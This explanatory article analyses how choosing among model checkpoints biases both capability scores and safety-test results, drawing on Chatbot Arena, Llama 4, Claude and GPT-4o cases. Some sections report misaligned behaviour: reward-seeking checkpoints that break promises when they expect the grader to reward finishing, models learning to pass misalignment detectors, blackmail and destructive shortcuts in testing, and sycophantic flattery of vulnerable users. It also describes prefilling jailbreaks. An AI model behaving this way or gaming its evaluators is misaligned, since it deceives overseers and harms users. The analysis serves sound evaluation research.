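If the luck roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the bias is σ times m<sub>K</sub>, the average maximum of K draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of three equally good options, for which the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. For ten options it is 1.54.

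Take ten checkpoints that each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a validation set of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 2.05 \text{ points}$$

and the bias is 1.54 × 2.05, or about 3.2 points. On average the developer would report 73.2% for a model that gets 70% right.

That figure assumes that each checkpoint's luck is independent of the others', which is unrealistic. All ten answer the same questions, and checkpoints from one run give many of the same answers, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. Shared luck does not help one checkpoint beat another. If the errors have correlation ρ, only the part that the checkpoints do not share affects who wins, and the bias falls to

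$$\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the bias in the example is about 1.4 points. At that correlation, if two checkpoints each score 70%, one is right and the other wrong on about 42 of the 500 questions. If they were independent, the number would be 210.

| Equally good checkpoints | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
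| 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The upward bias in the winner's score grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. It also falls slowly as the test gets longer, since halving it takes four times as many questions. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that for running totals, such as a count of correct answers, the first quarter of the observations generates half of the total bias, so there is particular reason to doubt early leads.

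Real checkpoints are rarely all equally good. Suppose there are only two, with independent errors on the same 500 questions. If they are equally good, the winner's score is 1.2 points too high on average. This bias falls to 0.7 points if one is truly 3 points better, and to 0.1 if it is 6 points better, because the better checkpoint then almost always wins. The bias is largest when the candidates are hardest to tell apart. The developer then loses little by choosing the wrong one, but the published score still makes the model look better than it should when people compare it with a competitor's.

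### Selection can also make the choice worse

Researchers knew about this problem long before large language models existed. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), Cawley and Talbot studied it in small classifiers that sort examples into two groups. They concluded that it affects any method that picks a model by optimizing a score on a limited sample.

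One experiment used 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, generated so that the true error of every classifier could be calculated. For each dataset, a search adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to reduce its error in cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps, then rose because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of the 64 examples. A developer who tries hundreds of blends of checkpoints runs the same risk.

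Cawley and Talbot also measured how much a common shortcut understates a classifier's error rate. The shortcut is to choose the settings once, using all the data, and then split the same data into training and test parts to measure the error. The careful method chooses the settings again for each split, using only the training part. On all 13 datasets they tried, the shortcut gave a lower error rate, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points.

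Those numbers are small, but so are the differences between competing methods. On a heart disease dataset, three kinds of classifier had error rates within 0.14 points of each other under careful testing. A second shortcut, which reuses settings chosen on the first five splits, lowered one classifier's measured error rate by 1.01 points. Across the 13 datasets, applying this shortcut to that classifier alone made it look significantly better than the other two, although careful testing had found no real difference. The shortcut also exaggerated performance most for the noisiest selection methods. If two developers publish their winners' validation scores, the score from the less reliable selection method may therefore be more inflated.

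### Seventy-five fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues measured selection bias in language models. Their 75 fine-tuning runs produced 1,038 checkpoints, 10 to 31 per run. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which suggests that choosing well is worth the effort.

Part of that gap is probably noise, since even equally good checkpoints would get different scores. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has 1,319 test questions. If ten checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 75% on it and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the expected gap between the best and worst scores would be about 1.6 points.

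To find out how much of the benefit was real, the team randomly split each run's test questions into two halves. They picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 splits of each run, using each half in turn to choose. The winner beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.80) on the questions used for choosing, but by only 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34) on the others. Almost all of the apparent gain was selection bias, and the bias was close to the 1.4 points in the worked example, although the number of questions and checkpoints varied.

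Picking the checkpoint that agrees most often with the others, which requires no answer key, gained 0.28 points on the questions used for choosing and lost 0.03 on the rest. Choosing without the correct answers reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

Chang and colleagues also separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a larger validation set leads to a better choice, that a rule picks better checkpoints than validation loss does, and that the rule does better than keeping the final checkpoint. They tested every chosen checkpoint on questions not used to choose it. The results for the rule that counts correct answers, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, are as follows.

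| Claim | Mathematics, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs | GSM8K with a larger validation set, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More validation questions help | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) |
| The rule beats loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) |
| The rule beats the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

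The mathematics column compares 32 validation examples with a little over 300, and the other two compare 32 questions with 1,024. More questions helped in every case. Choosing a checkpoint by counting correct answers clearly beat choosing by loss in two of the three comparisons, but did not clearly beat taking the last checkpoint in any. The common-sense results are the most convincing, because the team fixed its procedure before training those models and its choices before looking at the test results. The mathematics results come from a new analysis of finished runs.

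Choosing a checkpoint may still help. The interval from −0.36 to 1.34 includes gains that most developers would want, and Chang and colleagues call these comparisons unresolved rather than equal. Results also varied a lot across the 19 combinations of model, training method and mathematics dataset, with the rule doing better than the last checkpoint in nine and worse in ten. With only 32 validation examples, the rule's choices in mathematics were on average 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint (−0.71 to 0.06), so a very small validation set may be worse than none.

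These runs were also much smaller than those behind a commercial product. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and each fine-tuning dataset had about 2,700 examples. Sixty of the 75 runs were in mathematics, and most trained only a small set of added parameters. None used reinforcement learning, where performance can collapse late in training, which may make choosing a checkpoint carefully much more valuable.

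### Many entries, one published score

Selection bias can also affect public rankings. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the same formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to train their reward model. A model with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance of winning a vote, and one with a 50-point lead has about a 57% chance.

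Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unnamed variants on the site before a release and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each model who had made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

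The team then tried out the practice. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of them serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the same work gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the 50.)

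LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. The point about noise is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

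The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objects that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that the result depends on how much variation they chose to put in.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues consider 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The standard error is 6.3 points, and they estimate the bias at 17.7 points using a common approximation, σ√(2 ln K). That is too high for 50 variants, where the exact multiplier is 2.25 and the bias is about 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. A 14-point lead means a 52% chance of winning a vote. The bias is larger when there are fewer votes. The two identical copies had margins of error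 of about 20 points, and with that much noise the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 24 points.

Most of the simulated 50 points therefore comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena doesn't see this as a problem, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. According to The Decoder, it also said that helping models fit millions of people's preferences through testing is a good thing. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company that enters 20 candidates and publishes the best has an unfair advantage over one that enters a single candidate and gets a typical result. In their simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one this way. LMArena is more convincing on whether the winner's score is accurate, but Singh and colleagues have the better argument about whether the ranking compares companies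 fairly.

LMArena also points out that votes cast after the developer chooses a variant reduce the effect of earlier luck. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release. This reduces the bias, but if the model already had 2,000 votes before the choice and the leaderboard counts old and new votes equally, half the bias remains when LMArena removes the label.

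### The Llama 4 version that nobody could download

A score can also be accurate but belong to a different model from the one released. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model with that name ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released.

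LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. According to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*, LMArena changed its rules and tested the released model, which ranked below older competitors such as GPT-4o.

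More votes would have made the score of 1,417 more precise, but the score would still have belonged to a model that customers could not get.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the invented example of four checkpoints, this would mean publishing three accurate results that no single checkpoint achieved together: C's 84% in mathematics, A's 99% refusal rate and A's five-second answers.

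### When a fresh test set helps

A fresh test set removes selection bias if the developer chooses the checkpoint first, tests it once and publishes whatever score it gets. The winner's luck on the new questions is independent of its luck on the old ones, so it averages zero. In the example of ten equal checkpoints, the winner scores 73.2% on the old questions and, on average, 70% on 500 new ones. The new score is still imprecise, with a standard error of 2.05 points.

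The protection disappears if the developer uses the result to choose again. Suppose the winner does badly on the fresh test, so the developer tries the runner-up on it and releases whichever scored higher. The fresh test is then a second validation set. If the two candidates are equally good, the published score is 0.5 to 1.2 points too high, depending on how similar they are.

The new questions must also differ from the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts that reached Cohere's models through Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. An overlap this small would preserve little of the luck in the original score. The greater danger is that developers train on the old prompts. When Singh and colleagues drew 70% of a model's fine-tuning data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5%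 to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even so, training on one kind of prompt can double a model's score on similar prompts without improving its score on general knowledge.

Fresh questions cannot correct a mistake in the measurement itself. Add a term b<sub>k</sub> for whatever the test consistently overrates in checkpoint k:

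$$s_k = q_k + b_k + e_k$$

New questions change the luck e<sub>k</sub> but not b<sub>k</sub>, so they could not make up for the weakness of the judge that Park and colleagues used. If Chatbot Arena's voters prefer long answers with emoticons regardless of content, they will also favor such answers in any new round of voting.

Testing the winner on unused questions also doesn't show whether the developer chose the right checkpoint, because it gives no information about the rejected ones. Chang and colleagues could check their choice only because they tested both the chosen checkpoint and the last one on the same unused questions.

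Some developers have no questions to spare. One with 500 questions could choose on 250 and measure on the other 250, but the standard error of the measurement would rise to 2.9 points, and the choice would probably be worse as well. The alternative is to use all 500 for choosing and correct the winner's score afterwards by moving it toward the average score s̄ of all the candidates:

$$\hat{q}_k = \bar{s} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(1-\rho)}\,(s_k-\bar{s})$$

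Here τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracy. The developer can estimate it by subtracting the expected noise variance from the variance of the scores and taking the square root. If τ is 1 point and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the fraction is 0.54, so if the winner scored 2 points above the average, its true accuracy is probably only about 1.1 points above average. If the candidates are all equally good, τ is zero and the whole lead is noise. An outsider who sees only the winner's score cannot make this correction, because it requires the losing checkpoints' scores.

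## What changes when safety tests decide which checkpoint is kept?

A developer can use a safety test as a filter and release a checkpoint only if it passes. How much a reader can learn from a pass depends on what the developer did with the checkpoints that failed. The main concern here is misalignment, where a model acts on aims or habits its developer did not intend. A filter for misalignment is useful only if some candidates are more misaligned than others, and even checkpoints from one training run can differ a lot.

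### Safety differences within one run

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 throughout pretraining on small tasks in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one task, the model sees a series of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then has to solve a sum that breaks the pattern. It got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by those scores would not have noticed the swings. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

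The team then picked two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on these tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done consistently badly. They gave both the same post-training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

The gap in safety was wider. The team gave both checkpoints general post-training on 50,000 examples, 1,000 of them about safety, and then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint's robustness was 53%, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining and midtraining checkpoints, which developers normally build on.

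Wen and colleagues chose checkpoints at two extremes, so a random pair would probably differ less. A good result on one of their tests only weakly predicted good results on the others. Even scores on two versions of the same test, built from different collections of film reviews, had a correlation of only 0.43. Ai2's own post-training used far more data, which might have narrowed the gap.

Safety can also change within a few steps of fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which harmless instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps. It also cites models that stayed stable for several steps and then failed abruptly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during training on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's safety rate fell over the epochs, so a developer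 who kept the last checkpoint would have kept one of the least safe.

Reinforcement learning may cause a subtler change, making the model's good behaviour depend on what it thinks its automated grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

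In most situations, a model that serves its developer and a model that serves its grader do the same thing. To tell them apart, the team made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The team then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

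| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader, and a task about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern. This is a problem for anyone who wants to filter checkpoints with an honesty test. If the model recognises the test and expects a reward for honesty, the late checkpoint breaks its promise less often than the early one (9% against 24%). The developer would then keep the late checkpoint, although it breaks its promise more than twice as often when it expects a reward for finishing.

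The team also ran a larger set of experiments on coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. But the growth was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, and the evidence there was mixed.

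These results come from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. The team did not compare the fine-tuned copies broadly with the originals, so training on the documents may have changed more than the targeted beliefs. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

Suppose that 20% of a developer's candidates are misaligned and that the developer has an imperfect test. Misaligned candidates pass it 20% of the time, and the rest pass it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are misaligned, and 40 of those pass. Of the other 800, 720 pass. That makes 760 passes, of which 40, or about 5.3%, are misaligned. In general, if m is the share of candidates that are misaligned, f is their chance of passing and p is the chance for the others, then

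$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{m f}{m f + (1-m)\,p}$$

If the developer tests independent candidates one at a time and releases the first to pass, the chance that the released model is misaligned is still 5.3%, however many candidates failed before it. Each candidate has a 24% chance of failing, so the chance that candidate k is the first to pass is 0.24<sup>k−1</sup> × 0.76, and the chance that it is the first to pass and is misaligned is 0.24<sup>k−1</sup> × 0.04. Dividing the second number by the first cancels 0.24<sup>k−1</sup> and leaves 0.04 / 0.76, or 5.3%.

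A 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, builds its argument on this result, using more pessimistic numbers. It assumes that only 10% of the developer's ideas produce an aligned model, that aligned models pass the test 90% of the time, and that misaligned ones pass it 10% of the time. A developer who keeps training new models from random ideas until one passes will then end up with an aligned model half the time.

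The post contrasts this with penalizing failure on the test during training. It assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, slightly different parameters would give a model that is just as misaligned but passes. Training changes the parameters in small steps to avoid the penalty, so it will probably stop at that passing model. The developer then has a model that passes but still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

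The post's analogy is someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works well, but putting the sentence on a poster around the corner does not, because the first person to walk past can look up the translation.

From this the post concludes that training against a misalignment detector is "doomed" and that validating against one is a good idea. The second claim is better supported, because it follows from the arithmetic, while the first depends on the assumption about neighbours. But validation can help little in practice. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of candidates are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. It also acknowledges that developers do not draw candidates at random, since they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which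 the post considers a small step toward training on the test.

### Candidates that share a cause

The independence assumption is harder to defend. A commenter on the post expected the developer's ideas to succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, also calls independence very unrealistic and adds that each failure should therefore lower the developer's opinion of all its candidates, including the one that eventually passes.

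Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the developer has a good recipe, which produces misaligned models 5% of the time, and a one-in-three chance that it has a bad one, which produces them 50% of the time. The average is still 20%, and a first candidate that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being misaligned. But failures are more common with the bad recipe, so each failure makes it more likely that the developer has the bad one. If one candidate fails and the next passes, the released model has a 9.9% chance of being misaligned. If three fail before one passes, the chance is 16.8%.

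Checkpoints from a single run are more closely related than that. In the extreme case, five checkpoints are either all misaligned or all fine, and their test results differ only by chance. A misaligned run then gets five attempts, and the chance that at least one of its checkpoints passes is 67%, compared with 20% for a single attempt. If the developer releases the first checkpoint to pass, the chance that it is misaligned is 14.4%. As the number of checkpoints grows, that chance approaches 20%, the same as with no test.

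The swings that Wen and colleagues found suggest that real checkpoints are less similar than this, so the true figure for a single run would be lower. Still, a filter is weakest when it chooses among the candidates that are cheapest to produce. Independent candidates require separate training runs, and in the reply post's hypothetical, an organisation might accept throwing away only a few runs at $10 billion each.

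### Changes made after a failure

When a model fails a safety test, most developers change its training, for example by adding data, correcting a faulty reward or training for longer, and then test again. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that this cycle selects for passing the tests rather than for good behaviour. Training removes the misbehaviour that testers caught and leaves whatever they missed, and each fix gives the model another cue for recognising a test. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect is unknown.

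The reply post accepts that training on a test usually makes it a worse test, but says that the developer may still come out ahead. It writes the relationship in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

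A change to training can affect both factors on the right. The first falls if misaligned models get better at passing the tests, and the second rises if those models become rarer. In the running example, the odds are 4.5 × 4, or 18 to 1 in favour of alignment. The table shows how several possible changes would affect these odds if aligned candidates still passed 90% of the time.

| Effect of the change | Candidates misaligned | Misaligned candidates that pass | Passing candidates misaligned |
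|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 5.3% |
| Removes half the misalignment, test unaffected | 10% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Removes half, and the rest becomes harder to detect | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Only makes misalignment harder to detect | 20% | 50% | 12.2% |
| Teaches misaligned models to pass as often as the others | 20% | 90% | 20.0% |

The developer cannot easily tell which row applies, because the new candidates pass more often than the old ones did in every row from the second down. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for the pessimistic rows from an earlier experiment, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is more hopeful, and predicts that developers will learn how to prevent misalignment by iterating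 against their detectors, or even training against them. It predicts that this will be more useful the harder the detector is to fool. The reply post suggests doing some of this on runs the developer plans to throw away, so that the tests show which training methods work and the developer can drop the bad ones before the final run.

### The dispute over Claude 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 prompted an argument about using safety tests to choose a checkpoint. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic had run the same tests on many checkpoints during training and had used the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic had an unstated rule of training until enough of the tests passed and then releasing the result. The released model could then be a "lucky roll" that passes these tests but often fails similar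 ones Anthropic did not use.

Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment replied. One said the description fitted only mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and that Anthropic had not iterated very hard against the alignment assessment. Much of that assessment was a search for new ways to make the model misbehave, so there was less of a fixed test to learn. But this person accepted that a developer who keeps making changes until the search finds nothing will eventually have the same problem.

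The other co-author said the actual rule was to continue until staff were reasonably confident that no remaining issue was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. Anthropic did not reserve any test for the end, but it took account of which tests had influenced training and paid more attention to the others. The co-author also found the earlier checkpoints reassuring, because a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point in its development. That is a good argument for testing many checkpoints, and it makes the results for unreleased checkpoints part of the case for the released one.

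By 2026 Anthropic had a more explicit procedure. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model against a test can have a similar effect to training on it. Staff therefore keep an outer layer of audits and monitoring that they do not train against or use to develop fixes. When they find a problem through this layer, they build a small fixed test that reproduces it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For example, fixing the model's tendency to blackmail people in simulated office work took several months and used data very unlike the blackmail test. Anthropic has left some other problems alone because it does not yet understand their causes.

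For Mythos Preview, staff added training tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra access or taking destructive shortcuts. They developed these tasks without checking them against any of the safety tests. The most worrying behaviour had come up when employees used an early version for complex work, rather than in the tests, so that version might well have passed a filter based only on those tests.

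Anthropic believes there is a low risk that Mythos Preview has overfitted to its tests. Keeping an outer layer of tests separate is better than rerunning one set until the model passes, but the separation weakens with use. Once the outer layer reveals a problem and the repaired model is run through it again, its results have influenced which model is kept, so it is no longer a fresh test. Separation can also fail by accident. Anthropic tries not to train against the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because its monitors rely on that reasoning. But a technical error let the code that assigns rewards read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes.

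### What a reader needs in order to interpret a pass

Developers rely on these tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the company's alignment assessment as one of four reasons to believe that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely in its models. But in the running example, a released model that passed its test could have anything from a 1% to a 20% chance of being misaligned, depending on facts that the test result does not include.

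One of these is how many candidates the developer rejected. The count should include checkpoints from the same run, since each was another attempt. It should also come with some description of how the candidates were related, because three failures from one recipe are a worse sign than three from unrelated recipes.

A reader also needs to know what the developer changed between one candidate and the next. Changing the random seed leaves the test as informative as before, but new training data may make it less informative, especially if the data resembles the test. An explanation of why the earlier candidate failed makes it more plausible that the change fixed the problem rather than just hiding it.

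If a developer filtered checkpoints with the same test it reports, the released model was bound to pass, and its score is probably too high because of selection bias. A second test that played no part in the choice is much stronger evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, only 8 of the 40 misaligned candidates that passed the first test will pass the second, along with 648 of the other 720. The chance that a model with two passes is misaligned is then 1.2%. If the same misaligned models pass both tests, the chance stays close to 5.3%.

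A developer can keep its safety tests out of training and still use them to decide which checkpoint to keep. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it used none of the data or specific scenarios from its alignment testing to train the model, and that it generates many of the scenarios anew for each run. This rules out the most direct way for the model to learn the answers, but a developer could truthfully say the same after using those tests to reject ten checkpoints in a row.

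## Which developers have explained their choice, and what did they say?

OpenAI explained one of its choices in May 2025, after it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. Two small open projects, Paritok-4B and Agaram 2.5B, explained theirs in their 2026 technical reports. A full explanation would cover the alternatives, the selection rule, the evidence, any departures from the rule, and who decided. Each account covers some of these better than others.

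### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

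OpenAI published two explanations of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and does not discuss the decision to launch. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much fuller and covers how the company built, tested and approved the update.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

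Testing each change separately can easily miss this kind of problem. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 10 and each of three new signals has a weight of 2. Adding any one of them leaves the main signal with 83% of the total weight, but adding all three leaves it with 63%. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

OpenAI then tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. In-house experts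 also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well on its measurements. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which has the same title as OpenAI's, compares OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. He thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

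A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. ChatGPT's users like to be flattered, and OpenAI relied on their ratings both to train the update and, in part, to test it. Park and colleagues' PRAGREST had a similar weakness, because one judge both rewarded the model and selected the checkpoint.

### What reporters added

OpenAI's account describes deciding whether to launch a single candidate, whereas *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a choice among many. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their *New York Times* colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B tests.

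Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions only that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns," among other things. The difference matters because a model can bring people back by being useful or by telling them what they want to hear, and the return rate doesn't distinguish the two.

The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal testing. But a specific complaint about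 flattery would have been a much stronger reason to delay the launch than a feeling that something was off.

OpenAI also had to choose which version to go back to. It described the replacement as an earlier version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did not mention this reason in either of its two explanations.

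### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised six changes. It would:

1. approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good;
2. sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
3. give hands-on testing more weight;
4. improve its fixed tests and A/B tests;
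5. measure better how well models follow its published principles for their behaviour;
6. announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

It also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

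Better evidence came a week later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the model replacing it scored 0.052, and GPT-5's reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the replacement were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. So OpenAI had started to measure sycophancy in both kinds of test, as promised.

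The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the published results, part of the measured improvement may come from GPT-5 learning forms of sycophancy that the grader doesn't detect. The results from real traffic would have the same problem if they came from the same grader.

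OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is some evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to announce updates. It compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October, using new tests, including tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Both versions had been released, so the comparison shows what changed for users but not which candidates OpenAI rejected.

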